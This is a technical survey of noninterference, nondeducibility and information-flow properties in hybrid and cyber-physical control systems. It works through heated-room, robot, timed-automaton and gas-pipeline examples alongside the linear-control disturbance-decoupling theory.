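# Noninterference and information flow in cyber-physical and hybrid control systems

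## What noninterference means and how it applies to a controlled plant

Noninterference is a security property that holds when one part of a system has no effect on what another part shows. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* for multi-user systems, where a command from someone with access to secret files must not alter what a person without that access sees. SRI, the research institute where both worked, now says that one domain does not interfere with another if none of the first's actions can change the outputs later visible to the second.

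Their model moves from one discrete state to the next, as a computer does. Cars, insulin pumps and power grids fit it less easily because their software controls a physical process that changes continuously. Bohrer and Platzer pointed out in *A Hybrid, Dynamic Logic for Hybrid-Dynamic Information Flow* (2018) that information in such cyber-physical systems also travels through physical channels, such as transmission lines, pipelines, roadways and the human body. Two programs on separate machines that exchange no messages can still affect each other if both act on the same current, water or air.

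### A controller, its plant and two rooms

The plant is the physical process under control. A list of numbers, such as temperatures or speeds, describes its condition at any moment, and differential equations give the rate at which each number changes. A sensor turns one of these quantities into a reading. An actuator is a device, such as a heater, valve or motor, that acts on the plant. A controller, usually a program, uses the readings to compute a value for the actuator, called the actuator command.

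Consider two identical rooms with a wall between them and a heater in room 1 only. Let x₁ and x₂ be their temperatures relative to outdoors, so that zero means as cold as outside. Heat crosses the wall in proportion to the difference between the rooms, with coefficient k. It also escapes outdoors from each room in proportion to that room's temperature, with coefficient h. Both coefficients are positive. The controller sets u, the rate at which the heater warms room 1. With a prime for the rate of change, the plant is:

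x₁′ = −(k + h)x₁ + kx₂ + u

x₂′ = kx₁ − (k + h)x₂

The first equation adds the heat exchange through the wall, k(x₂ − x₁), the loss to the outdoors, −hx₁, and the heating, u. The second has the corresponding exchange and loss terms for room 2 but no heating term.

Software acts on such a plant in steps. A thermostat program might run once a minute, read x₁, set u and then wait while the temperatures drift. A system that combines discrete computation steps with continuous change is called a hybrid system. It can be written as a hybrid program, in which "follow these differential equations for a while" is an instruction. The usual form is (ctrl; plant)\*, which means a controller step followed by plant evolution, repeated any number of times. Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021) also use this form in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*.

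Xiang and colleagues use the running example of a car that must stop before an obstacle. The distance to the obstacle shrinks at the car's speed, and the speed changes at the acceleration that the controller last set. The controller acts at least once every ε seconds. It may always brake, and it may accelerate if doing so for the next ε seconds would still leave room to stop. Each measured quantity has two variables, one for its physical value and one for its sensed value, and each controller step begins by copying the physical value into the sensed one. To model an attacker who has taken over the speed sensor, they drop the requirement that the physical and sensed speeds agree.

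This car model is nondeterministic, so one starting state can lead to many runs. When both braking and accelerating are allowed, the model does not specify which one happens, and the plant may evolve for any time up to ε before the next controller step. This nondeterminism is useful in a safety proof, which then covers every controller that stays within the allowed choices, but it makes noninterference harder to define.

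### Noninterference in a deterministic system

Goguen and Meseguer start from a state machine with sets of users, states, commands and outputs. One function gives the next state when a user issues a command, and another gives what each user sees in each state. The initial state is fixed, so a sequence w of user-command pairs determines everything that every user sees.

In words, a group of users G does not interfere with a group G′ if what G does has no effect on what G′ sees. To test this, take any sequence w, strike out every command that a member of G issued, and run the machine again from the start. Write P_G(w) for the shortened sequence and wᵤ for what user u sees after w. (In this formula u is a user; everywhere else it is the heating command.) Then G does not interfere with G′ exactly when

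wᵤ = P_G(w)ᵤ for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

The same definition applies to a set of commands instead of a set of users. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, the set contains the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F. If those commands do not interfere with some user, and F did not exist at the start, that user always gets the answer that F does not exist, whatever the commands have done.

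The formula compares a run that contains G's commands with a run that lacks them. For a plant, it is more convenient to compare two runs in which the source (the input or component whose influence one wants to limit) takes any two values, because an input such as a heater command is a number at every moment and there is no obvious way to delete it. For a deterministic machine, the two comparisons are equivalent. If w and w′ differ only in G's commands, deleting those commands leaves the same sequence, so the formula implies that the user sees the same thing after w and w′. Conversely, the shortened sequence itself differs from w only in G's commands, so the second comparison includes the first.

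So let s be the source, let b stand for all the other inputs together with the initial state, and let y(s, b) be everything that someone observes or wants to protect. Noninterference then requires that

y(s, b) = y(s′, b) for all s, s′ and b.

Noninterference requires that two runs that differ only in the source have the same y. This definition is older than the term "noninterference". Stephen Chong of Harvard University, who co-wrote the sensor-attack paper, says that Cohen's "strong dependency" from 1976 is essentially the definition used today.

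### Nondeducibility, for systems that leave choices open

The formula assumes that s and b determine y. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990), lists determinism among the assumptions on which the adequacy of Goguen and Meseguer's definition depends. The car model is not deterministic, since two runs from the same state with the same sensors can diverge when one brakes and the other accelerates. The system would therefore fail a requirement that every pair of runs agree, even if the source had no influence.

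David Sutherland offered a different definition in 1986. Treat each possible execution as a world w. Let g(w) be the secret in that world and h(w) what the observer sees in it (this h has nothing to do with heat loss). As Halpern and O'Neill (2018), in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, state the condition, no information flows from g to h if

for all worlds w and w′ there is a world w″ with g(w″) = g(w) and h(w″) = h(w′).

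Every possible secret is thus compatible with every possible observation, so the observer cannot rule out any possible value of the secret. This property is usually called nondeducibility.

A system can satisfy nondeducibility but violate noninterference. *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, gives a small cipher as an example. One user writes a secret message in bits, a second user generates a random bit for each message bit, and an observer receives 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they match. An observer who receives 1 knows only that the pair was (0, 1) or (1, 0), so the message bit could be either 0 or 1, and the system satisfies nondeducibility. But if the random bit is held fixed, flipping the message bit flips the output, so the message interferes with what the observer sees. According to the slides, the two definitions are equivalent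 for a deterministic system with one secret user and one observer.

Nondeducibility is a weak condition. Suppose that in the same cipher, the second user's bits are 0 in 99 cases out of 100. Each observation is still compatible with both message bits, so the definition is satisfied, but the observer can read nearly the whole message. Definitions like this, which consider what is possible but not how likely it is, are called possibilistic.

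McLean also objects that Sutherland's condition is symmetric in g and h, so if no information flows from the secret to the observer, none flows the other way either. He concludes that the condition describes the sharing of information, not its flow, and does not distinguish a legitimate flow into a secret audit file from a leak out of one. The objection is fair, but Bohrer and Platzer chose nondeducibility for their power grid because it is often the strongest property one can hope to achieve in a nondeterministic system.

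### Why testing runs one at a time fails

Most verification of control software concerns safety, meaning that something bad never happens, such as a car reaching an obstacle. A single run in which the distance to the obstacle falls to zero violates safety, whatever happens later in that run. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call a set of permitted runs a trace property, where a trace is one run written as a sequence of states. A system satisfies a trace property if all its runs belong to the set. Safety properties are trace properties whose violations can always be detected in a finite stretch of a single run.

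Noninterference is not a trace property, which can be proved with three programs that each take a secret bit and print one bit. Program A always prints 0 and program B always prints 1, so both keep the secret. Program C prints the secret. Its run with secret 0 is also a run of A, and its run with secret 1 is also a run of B. Any test that examines runs one at a time and accepts both A and B must therefore accept C, even though C leaks the secret.

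Clarkson and Schneider instead judge a system by its whole set of runs. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the system's set of runs is a member. Noninterference and nondeducibility are hyperproperties. So is a bound on the mean response time over all runs, because whether one slow response is tolerable depends on the others.

Noninterference and nondeducibility differ in whether a finite set of runs can refute them. Two runs refute noninterference if they agree on everything but the source and what an observer sees differs at some point. Properties that a pair of runs can refute in this way are suited to self-composition, which joins two renamed copies of a system so that a question about pairs of runs becomes a safety question about single runs of the joined system. Nondeducibility requires certain runs to exist, and no finite set of runs can refute it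 because a run not yet seen might supply the missing explanation. Clarkson and Schneider prove that possibilistic policies are never safety hyperproperties. Their reduction to safety therefore does not apply to such policies, since it covers only safety hyperproperties that some fixed number of runs is always enough to refute.

Nondeducibility also creates a practical problem for designers, who commonly verify a loose model first and then build a controller that takes only some of the choices the model allows. A safety proof still holds for the controller, since removing runs cannot introduce a bad one, but nondeducibility may not hold. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always takes the third option prints the secret, even though every one of its runs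 was a run of the original.

### Secrets, untrusted inputs and confinement

Nothing in the formula for noninterference fixes what the source is or why anyone would want to limit it. Li, Mao and Zdancewic, in *Information Integrity Policies*, write the same condition out twice to make the point. First, a program f takes a secret and a public input and returns a secret and a public output. It is noninterfering if

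f(a, b) = (c, d) implies f(a′, b) = (c′, d) for all a and a′.

Confidentiality requires that changing the secret input from a to a′ leave the public output d unchanged, though the secret output may change. Replacing "secret" with "tainted" and "public" with "untainted" in the same formula gives integrity, which requires that an untrusted input have no effect on a trusted output. Biba is credited with first observing that confidentiality and integrity are duals.

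The confidentiality and integrity readings share a formula but use the labels "high" and "low" for inputs and outputs in opposite ways. Clarkson and Schneider write about confidentiality, where "high" means secret and the forbidden flow runs from high to low. Xiang and colleagues write about integrity, where "high" means trustworthy and the forbidden flow runs from low to high. The terms "source" and "protected variable" avoid the confusion.

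| Reading | Source | Must not depend on the source | Forbidden flow in the usual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | a secret | what an observer sees | high to low |
| Integrity | an untrusted input | a protected variable | low to high |
| Confinement of a controller | an actuator command | plant variables outside the controller's remit | low to high |

The table's last row is a case of integrity. Confinement requires a controller to affect the world only through designated actuators and only in designated variables. Goguen and Meseguer already named confinement among the policies their approach could express, and control software has long used the part of the idea that applies to software. Di Vito (1999), in *A Model of Cooperative Noninterference for Integrated Modular Avionics*, applied noninterference to aircraft functions that share one computer, to show that they do not affect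 one another unintentionally. Zhao (2015), in *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels*, describes small operating systems that divide a machine into partitions and are meant to prevent software in one partition from commanding the actuators of another. Such a kernel can guarantee that the thermostat program writes only to the heater in room 1, but it does not control the flow of heat through the wall.

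Li and colleagues warn that this kind of integrity is weaker than practice requires. Noninterference rules out one influence on the protected variable but does not ensure that the variable has an acceptable value. The property holds, for example, if room 2 freezes every night in exactly the same way whatever the heater in room 1 does.

Correlation is not evidence of interference, either. McLean describes a system that must write each item to a secret audit file before writing it to a public file. The public file then follows the secret one, but the secret file does not cause its contents. Likewise, sunshine on both rooms would make x₁ and x₂ rise together even with the heater off. Noninterference avoids treating this correlation as interference by comparing two runs with the same sunshine.

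Nondeducibility is a poor tool for confinement for the same reason. Suppose something in room 2 adds heating or cooling at an unpredictable rate q, so that x₂′ = kx₁ − (k + h)x₂ + q. For any smooth x₂ and any heater command in room 1, setting q = x₂′ − kx₁ + (k + h)x₂ produces that x₂. Someone in room 2 with a thermometer therefore can't rule out any heater command, so nondeducibility holds even if the heater is warming room 2. A claim about protected variables has to compare two runs with the same q. Xiang and colleagues ran into this problem in their proofs, where certain nondeterministic choices must be the same in both executions.

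Without q, the two rooms form a deterministic plant, so interference can be defined exactly. The source is the entire course of the command u over time, whether a hand-written thermostat or a trained neural network produces it, and the protected variable is x₂. With k, h and both starting temperatures fixed, u interferes with x₂ if there are two courses of u for which x₂ differs at some moment. The same condition applies to confidentiality. If u follows the comings and goings of the person in room 1, the condition determines whether a neighbour with a perfect thermometer in room 2 could learn anything about those movements.

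The controller's program contains no variable for room 2, and u does not appear in the equation for x₂. But u appears in the equation for x₁, and x₁ appears in the equation for x₂. These two dependencies do not by themselves prove that u interferes with x₂. Goguen and Meseguer deliberately did not assume that interference is transitive, and they criticised methods that chain possible flows together for producing many cases that cannot occur. A test on the derivatives of x₂, available in linear control theory since 1969, determines whether u influences x₂ through x₁.

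## When one input leaves a variable untouched: linear control theory since 1969

More than a decade before Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference, control theorists asked when a disturbance has no effect on an output. The disturbance might be wind on an aircraft, and the output might be the angle the pilot wants to hold steady. For a plant with linear equations, a few matrix multiplications answer the question exactly.

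### The derivative test

Write the plant as

x′ = Ax + Ed

y = Cx

where x is the list of the plant's n variables, d is the source and y is the protected variable. The matrix A holds the coefficients with which the plant's variables act on one another, E holds the coefficients with which the source enters each equation, and C picks y out of x. To keep things simple, let d and y be single numbers at each moment. Now compare two runs that start from the same state and differ only in d. The source never affects y exactly when

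CAⁱE = 0 for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

Differentiating y shows why. Its first derivative is

y′ = CAx + CEd.

If CE is not zero, two runs with different values of d at the start have different slopes there, and y differs a moment later. If CE is zero, d drops out, leaving y′ = CAx, and the next derivative is

y″ = CA²x + CAEd.

The same reasoning applies to CAE, then to CA²E, and so on. The source has an effect if any of these products is nonzero.

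If all n products are zero, d is absent from the first n derivatives of y. It is also absent from the later ones, because Aⁿ is a weighted sum of the lower powers of A (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem). The nth derivative of y is therefore the same weighted sum of y and its first n − 1 derivatives, which gives a differential equation for y that does not contain d. Both runs start from the same state, so this equation has the same starting values in both, and y is the same at every later time.

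In the two rooms, the source is the heater command u and the protected variable is x₂. The heater acts only on room 1, so E is the column (1, 0) and CE = 0. The product AE is the first column of A, which is (−(k + h), k). Its second entry is CAE, so CAE = k. Written out in full, the second derivative is

x₂″ = −2k(k + h)x₁ + (k² + (k + h)²)x₂ + ku.

So u interferes with x₂ for every nonzero k, however thick the wall. Here u does affect x₂ through x₁, although the existence of that chain was not enough to prove it.

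The test gives only a yes or a no. If k is 0.1 per hour and the heater can warm room 1 by 10 degrees an hour, switching it on raises x₂ by about 0.005 degrees in the first six minutes. The test counts this as interference, just as it would a rise of five degrees. Measuring the size of the effect requires other tools.

The test also has to check every i up to n − 1. In a row of n rooms with a heater in the first, heat must cross n − 1 walls to reach the last. Every product up to CAⁿ⁻²E is therefore zero, but CAⁿ⁻¹E is kⁿ⁻¹.

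### Removing an influence by feedback

Designers usually want to get rid of an influence, not just detect it. Suppose room 2 has a device that heats or cools it at a rate v, so that

x₂′ = kx₁ − (k + h)x₂ + v.

If a second controller measures x₁ and sets v = −kx₁, the equation becomes x₂′ = −(k + h)x₂. This no longer depends on room 1, so the heater there has no effect on x₂.

The general version is the disturbance decoupling problem. The plant is x′ = Ax + Bv + Ed, the controller sets v = Fx, and the designer looks for a matrix F that stops d from affecting y. Substituting Fx for v turns A into A + BF, so F must satisfy C(A + BF)ⁱE = 0 for every i. These equations are awkward to solve directly because F appears inside the powers.

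A geometric approach avoids this problem. Basile and Marro (1969) defined the subspaces it needs in *Controlled and conditioned invariant subspaces in linear system theory*. According to Marro and Barbagli, in *The Algebraic Output Feedback in the Light of Dual-Lattice Structures*, the first application of such methods was to disturbance decoupling. Basile and Marro applied them to it, and Wonham and Morse did so independently in a paper published in 1970.

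The difference between the states of the two runs starts at zero. The source can push it only in directions in im E, the image of E, and the plant's dynamics then move it further. The protected variable stays the same in both runs as long as the difference remains in ker C, the set of vectors z with Cz = 0. The designer therefore needs a subspace V inside ker C that contains im E and that the difference never leaves.

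Without a controller, V must be invariant, meaning that Az is in V whenever z is. A controller relaxes this requirement, because Az may leave V if v can cancel the part outside V. A subspace V is controlled invariant if, for every z in V, Az is the sum of a vector in V and a vector in im B, the set of directions in which v can act. A single F then works for the whole subspace. It can be built by choosing, for each vector z in a basis of V, a v that cancels the part of Az outside V, and then extending linearly to the rest of V.

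To find the largest such subspace inside ker C, start with all of ker C and throw out whatever the controller cannot hold:

V₀ = ker C

Vᵢ₊₁ = the set of z in ker C for which Az is in Vᵢ + im B

Each subspace lies inside the one before it, and any step that changes the subspace lowers its dimension by at least one. The recursion therefore stops within n − 1 steps, at a subspace usually written V\*. Some F solves the problem exactly when

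im E ⊆ V\*.

Lebon and Altafini (2025) give a recent statement of the recursion and this condition in *Geometric Control Theory Over Networks*. When there is no controller, B = 0, the recursion keeps only the vectors z for which every CAⁱz is zero, and the condition reduces to the derivative test.

In the two rooms, ker C is the line x₂ = 0. The plant maps (1, 0), which spans this line, to (−(k + h), k), and the device in room 2 can cancel the second component, k. So V\* is the whole line. It contains E, so the problem has a solution, as the choice v = −kx₁ already showed.

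That solution needs a thermometer in room 1. A controller that could measure only x₂ could not react until the heater had already changed x₂. Lebon and Altafini note that measuring every variable may not be realistic in large networks, and they give separate conditions for controllers that measure only some of them.

### Routes that cancel

We can represent the system as a graph, with an arrow from the source to each variable whose equation contains the source, and from each variable to every variable whose equation contains that one. If y is one of the plant's variables, CAⁱE is the sum of the products of the coefficients along each route of i + 1 arrows from the source to y, including routes that visit a variable more than once.

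If there is no route at all, every product is zero and the source has no effect. The syntactic checks that security researchers later wrote for hybrid systems rely on this fact. The converse is false, because the contributions of different routes can add up to zero. Consider

x₁′ = u

x₂′ = u

x₃′ = x₁ − x₂

These could be the equations of a small robot with two driven wheels one metre apart, where x₁ and x₂ are the wheel speeds and x₃ is the heading in radians. One throttle command u accelerates both wheels. Two paths lead from u to x₃, one through each wheel, but CE = 0, CAE = 1 − 1 = 0 and CA²E = 0. The throttle changes both speeds equally, so their difference stays constant and the heading does not depend on u.

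If one motor responds one per cent more strongly, so that x₂′ = 1.01u, then CAE = −0.01 and the influence returns. Accelerating at 0.2 metres per second squared for ten seconds now turns the robot by 0.1 radians, or about six degrees, compared with a run with the throttle off. No two real motors match exactly, so the noninterference proved for the ideal robot is of little use for a real one.

Feedback that decouples a disturbance is just as fragile, because it also works by cancellation. If the controller in room 2 underestimates k by one per cent and sets v = −0.99kx₁, CAE is 0.01k instead of zero. Lebon and Altafini give a subtler case with five variables. The disturbance reaches the target through a variable p that the controller cannot measure, and also drives a variable m that it can. The disturbance moves p and m in a fixed proportion, so feeding back the right multiple of m cancels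 the effect of p. That multiple is a ratio made up of three of the plant's coefficients, and the designer must know it exactly.

Some plants make cancellation impossible. In a building where heat only flows between rooms, for example, all the coefficients linking one room to another are positive. The shortest routes from a heater to a room then contribute positive amounts that nothing can cancel, so the heater interferes with every room that a route reaches.

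### Which conclusions survive a change of parameters

Structural systems theory is the study of what one can conclude from the arrows alone. Lin began it in 1974 by introducing structural controllability, according to the survey *Structural Systems Theory* (Ramos, Aguiar and Pequito, 2020). The theory treats each coefficient as either a fixed zero or a free parameter, and concerns properties that hold for almost all values of the free parameters. "Almost all" means that values drawn at random from continuous distributions have the property with probability one.

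For influence, the answer follows from a theorem in van der Woude's *A Graph Theoretic Characterization for the Rank of the Transfer Matrix*. The transfer matrix, C(sI − A)⁻¹E, describes how inputs affect outputs, and it is zero exactly when every CAⁱE is zero. For almost all parameter values, its rank equals the largest number of routes from inputs to outputs that have no variable in common. With one source and one protected variable, a single route makes the rank 1 for almost all parameter values. The source therefore affects the protected variable for almost all parameter values if a route exists, and for none otherwise.

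The robot example agrees with this result. Let α and β be the strengths of its motors, and let γ and −δ be the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ in the equation for the heading. Then CAE = αγ − βδ. This is zero only on a surface in the space of the four parameters, and a small error in any one parameter moves the robot off that surface.

But the theory assumes that the parameters are independent, as Ramos and colleagues stress, and in a physical plant they often are not. For example, suppose a motor between two carts on a frictionless track pushes one forward and the other back with the same force u. If the masses are m₁ and m₂, the speeds obey v₁′ = u/m₁ and v₂′ = −u/m₂, and the centre of mass moves at the speed (m₁v₁ + m₂v₂)/(m₁ + m₂). The force u acts on the centre of mass through each cart, and the two contributions, 1/(m₁ + m₂) and −1/(m₁ + m₂), cancel for every choice of masses because action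 equals reaction. A structural analysis that treated the four coefficients in these equations as free would wrongly conclude that the motor almost always moves the centre of mass.

A claim of noninterference is therefore safe if no path connects the input to the variable, or if a physical law makes the effects cancel, but not if they cancel only because two components happen to match.

Structural conditions also exist for feedback. In Lebon and Altafini's version, decoupling is possible if a control input acts somewhere on every route from the disturbance to the target. One well-placed input is enough in their example with seven variables, two disturbances and two targets, and an efficient algorithm finds the smallest set of inputs in general. The arrows are enough to choose where the inputs go, but the feedback is still fragile because computing it requires the numerical values of the coefficients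 it has to cancel.

### Influence is not observability

The derivative test looks much like control theory's test for observability. A plant is observable if someone who records y and knows the inputs can work out its initial state, which is possible exactly when no nonzero vector z makes all of Cz, CAz, …, CAⁿ⁻¹z zero. Prabhakar and Köpf (2013), in *Verifying Information Flow Properties of Hybrid Systems*, warn against equating observability with noninterference. They remark that observability concerns estimating a system's state from its output, while noninterference concerns inferring secret inputs or secret parts of the state from what is public.

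If a third room is sealed off from the other two, a thermometer in room 2 gives no information about it, so the plant is not observable. The heater in room 1 still interferes with room 2, so interference does not require observability. A source can leave y unaffected only by acting in directions that cannot be observed from y. In an observable plant, therefore, any source that acts on the plant at all affects y, because a nonzero E cannot make every CAⁱE zero.

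Prabhakar and Köpf's definition of noninterference also lets the two runs start from different values of the secret variables. As a result, if the throttle is secret and the heading is public, the ideal robot violates the definition however its wheel speeds are labelled, even though the throttle has no effect on the heading. If both wheel speeds are secret, two runs may start with different speeds and then turn differently. If either is public, the throttle changes a public variable.

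Comparing two runs that start from the same state suits confinement, where the source is the commands a controller issues from then on. If the plant's current state is itself secret, the comparison must allow the runs to start from different states, and a cancellation like the robot's no longer helps.

### Decoupling as a security property

For a deterministic linear plant, disturbance decoupling is noninterference with the disturbance as the source. Few published papers make this connection explicitly. Two others come close, one starting from disturbance decoupling and the other from noninterference.

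Fang, Johansson and colleagues (2019) propose a security property called attack decoupling in *Two-Way Coding and Attack Decoupling in Control Systems Under Injection Attacks*. The plant's input and output must not respond to any signal an attacker injects, but must still respond to the operator's reference signal. They describe attack decoupling as closely related to disturbance decoupling, which protects only the plant's output.

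Fang and colleagues consider an attacker who adds a false signal to messages on the network between controller and plant. In an ordinary feedback loop, blocking this signal would also block the operator's reference signal. They therefore put a coding step at each end of the network that mixes outgoing commands with returning readings. The effect of false readings on the plant is then proportional to the difference between two terms, and the designer can cancel it by making the terms equal.

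This is exact cancellation again, but the two terms that cancel contain only the coding's constants and the controller's gain. They contain no plant coefficients, so an error in the plant model does not restore the attacker's influence. The method requires a constant-gain controller, which cannot stabilise some plants. Fang and colleagues also prove that the method cannot block false readings and false commands at the same time.

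In *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016), Weerakkody, Sinopoli and colleagues start from noninterference instead. They treat an attacker's inputs to a noisy linear system as the source of information and the sensor outputs as what the defender observes. Their measure of information flow is zero exactly when the attack leaves the probability distribution of the outputs unchanged, a condition called probabilistic noninterference.

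### When the equations themselves change

The derivative test assumes that one set of equations holds throughout, but software often breaks this assumption. Suppose the wall between the two rooms insulates perfectly (k = 0), but a controller runs a fan in room 2 whenever room 1 is above a certain temperature. With the fan off, x₂′ = −hx₂; with it on, room 2 loses heat twice as fast, so x₂′ = −2hx₂. Neither equation contains x₁ or u, so the test detects no influence in either case.

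The heater still affects room 2, because u determines when room 1 crosses the threshold, and that crossing determines which of the two equations room 2 follows. A definition of noninterference for hybrid systems has to cover influence through such a switch as well as through the equations.

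## Clocks, pipelines and power grids as event models, 2004–2017

Lanotte, Maggiolo-Schettini and Tini (2004), in *Information flow in hybrid systems*, made an early attempt to handle software and its continuous surroundings together. They defined new classes of hybrid systems and a logic for specifying information flows in them. With this logic one can describe a leak or certify that suspicious-looking behaviour leaks nothing. Their procedure for checking a system against a formula gives a correct answer whenever it finishes, but they could guarantee that it finishes for only one class of systems.

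Later work on time, the simplest continuous variable, showed that some limit of this kind is unavoidable.

### Noninterference with clocks

A timed automaton, one of the simplest kinds of hybrid system, is a finite-state machine with clocks. The clocks all run at the same rate, x′ = 1. A move from one state to another can reset a clock, and it can depend on how a clock compares with a whole number.

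*Control and Synthesis of Non-Interferent Timed Systems* (Benattar, Cassez and colleagues, 2012) divides a machine's actions into secret and public ones and compares two versions of the machine. Secret actions cannot happen in the first version. They can in the second, but an observer sees only the public actions and the exact time of each. The machine is noninterfering if both versions can produce the same timed sequences of public actions. The second version can always produce every sequence the first can, so it is enough to check that it cannot produce any others.

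Noninterference here requires that whatever the observer sees could also have happened without any secret action. This extends Goguen and Meseguer's deletion of commands to nondeterministic machines.

A model that leaves out time can miss a leak or show one that cannot occur. In one of the paper's examples, the public action can occur at time 2.5 only if the secret action came first, so the machine leaks. Without clocks the same machine is secure, because the public action can occur either way. In another example, two public actions in a certain order would reveal the secret, but the time limits prevent that order. A third machine leaks if a certain constant is 1 and is secure if the constant is 2.

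No algorithm can decide this property for every timed automaton. Given any two timed automata, A₁ and A₂, one can build a machine that starts with either an invisible step into A₁ or a secret action into A₂. An observer may see a timed sequence from either automaton, but only from A₁ if secret actions are disabled. The machine is therefore noninterfering exactly when A₁ can produce every timed sequence that A₂ can, and earlier work had proved that question undecidable. The property becomes decidable for automata that are deterministic once their secret actions are removed.

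Benattar and colleagues also study two stricter properties, which compare the versions step by step. The stricter of the two uses bisimulation, a matching of states in which each version can copy every move of the other and arrive at matching states again. Suppose a machine can perform a public action p, but may first perform a secret action that leaves it stuck. With or without the secret action, the observer sees either p or nothing, so the sequences are the same. But the versions are not bisimilar, because only the version with the secret action can silently reach a state where p is no longer possible.

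The stricter properties are decidable for all timed automata, although the weaker one is not:

| Property | Without clocks | With clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Same sequences, any machine | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Same sequences, deterministic without its secret actions | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Step-by-step matching | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |

PSPACE-complete problems need only a polynomial amount of memory but probably exponential time, and EXPTIME-complete problems certainly need exponential time.

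If a machine leaks, a controller might make it secure by disabling some of its actions. Without clocks, if any controller succeeds, so does the one that disables everything it can, but this is not always true with clocks. In one example, disabling an action a leaves the machine insecure, but forcing a to happen by time 4 makes it secure, because the machine never reaches the moves that leak. Disabling too little can also do harm. In another example, blocking one action in one state makes a secure machine insecure. For the deterministic class, Benattar and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm that finds the largest secure version of the machine by solving a series of games in which the controller must avoid bad states.

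Opacity, a related property, requires every run that visits a secret state to look, to the observer, like some run that does not. Cassez proved that opacity is undecidable for timed automata if the observer sees the exact time of each observable action. *Buffered Control for Opacity in Timed Automata* (André, Dépernet and Lefaucheux, 2026) lists restrictions that make it decidable again, such as allowing actions only at whole-number times or letting the observer learn only how long the run took.

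A third restriction limits the observer's precision. Suppose an action occurs at times 0.2 and 1.2. An observer with a perfect clock knows that the occurrences are exactly one unit apart, which may identify the secret. An observer who learns only the order of events within each unit of time cannot know this. Opacity against this second observer is decidable, but André and colleagues prove that whether a controller can enforce it is again undecidable in general. Enforcement becomes decidable if the controller changes its set of permitted actions at most a fixed number of times per time unit, or if the observer can see and tell apart all the actions that the controller controls.

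Every timed automaton is a hybrid system, so no algorithm can decide these properties for all hybrid systems. The difficulty comes from combining continuous variables with free choices, since the derivative test can decide the properties for any deterministic linear plant with a few matrix products. For a plant that has both, one can restrict the class of systems, accept a procedure that may never finish, prove each case separately or simplify the plant. Bruce McMillin's group at the Missouri University of Science and Technology simplified the plant, replacing its continuous behaviour with a finite set of events that a program could check.

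### What a neighbour on the pipeline can infer

The group's early work was on power grids with FACTS devices, which electronically adjust the flow of power along particular lines. Tang and McMillin reported in *Security Property Violation in CPS through Timing* (2008) that timing can break a security property of such a system. Akella's master's thesis under McMillin, *Information flow properties for cyber-physical systems* (2009), set out to generalise the approach using a gas pipeline.

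In the thesis, three operators, A, B and C, each control one section of the pipeline. Gas enters through C's section and then divides between A's and B's. Each operator can raise or lower the flow in its own section and can measure the gas only there. If fa, fb and fc are the three flows, then

fc = fa + fb.

This holds at every moment because Akella treats the gas as incompressible, so none can accumulate in the pipes. A and C want to coordinate their actions without B finding out. The secret events are the changes A and C make. B, the observer, sees only changes in its own flow.

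Suppose fa = 1, fb = 1 and fc = 2, and A raises its flow to 1.5 while the supply through C stays at 2. B's flow falls to 0.5, although B has given no command. B can conclude that someone else acted and that fc − fa fell by 0.5. But the same drop would follow if A did nothing and C cut the supply to 1.5, so B can't tell which of them acted. If A and C each raise their flow by 0.5, B sees no change. With a second meter on C's section, B could calculate fa exactly.

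*Analysis of Information Flow Security in Cyber-physical Systems* (Akella, Tang and McMillin, 2010) starts from the premise that physical actions disclose information to anyone who observes them. It finds that the combination of physics and software in a gas pipeline and a smart grid can both protect information and reveal it. In the smart grid, FACTS devices exchange confidential messages and then change the flow of power. Encryption can protect the messages, but the currents at a junction must still balance, so a change on one line shows up on others.

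One of the paper's two methods tests traces, the sequences of events that the system can produce, for nondeducibility and noninference. A system satisfies noninference if, for every trace, some trace without secret events looks the same to the observer. In the example above, B's flow falls although B has given no command. The conservation law rules this out unless A or C acts, so noninference fails. B still cannot deduce which of the two acted, so nondeducibility holds for that question.

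The other method is process algebra, a notation for building large systems from small ones that perform actions and communicate. It reduces a security question to whether two processes are equivalent. The 2009 thesis uses it to check a property called bisimulation-based nondeducibility on composition, or BNDC. Let E be the system and H the set of secret actions. E satisfies BNDC if

E \ H ≈ (E | Π) \ H for every process Π that performs only secret actions.

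Here E | Π means that E and Π run in parallel, and ≈ means that a public observer cannot tell the two sides apart by bisimulation. The symbol \ H blocks secret actions except those that E and Π perform jointly, which the observer does not see. Under this condition, nothing a secret user does through the system may change what the public observer can see.

Akella first checks the pipeline by hand. The model has two possible cycles. In the first, A and C make a change and B's flow then changes. In the second, B makes a change and the flow at A or C then changes. On the left side of the formula, nobody supplies the secret commands, so only the second cycle can start. On the right side, Π can supply them, and B experiences a change that it did not start. The two sides differ, so the pipeline violates BNDC.

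The thesis then uses an automatic checker called CoPS, which needs a finite model. Akella therefore allows fa and fb only the values 0, k/2 and k, where k is a fixed amount of flow. That gives nine combinations, and the conservation law sets fc in each. Akella reports that BNDC holds in each of the automated models, including one with five flow levels instead of three. Going from three levels to five increased the number of states from 242 to 1,458.

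These positive results do not overturn the hand check. The code printed in the thesis treats every command and flow change, including B's own, as secret. It blocks the only other actions, which carry the flow values. A public observer therefore sees nothing, and BNDC would hold for any plant coded this way.

One of the models also breaks the conservation law by reaching a state where only B's flow has changed. Akella admits this is physically impossible and attributes it to the coarse flow levels. The hand check is the better evidence, and like the arithmetic, it shows that B learns about A and C unless they keep B's flow constant.

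Akella (2012) again used process algebra, expressing the nondeducibility of a smart grid in the π-calculus, which can distinguish between more kinds of behaviour than the other process algebras. Akella (2013), a doctoral dissertation, proposed process algebra as a single framework for the software, the plant and the attacker.

### Operators who cannot deduce the plant's state

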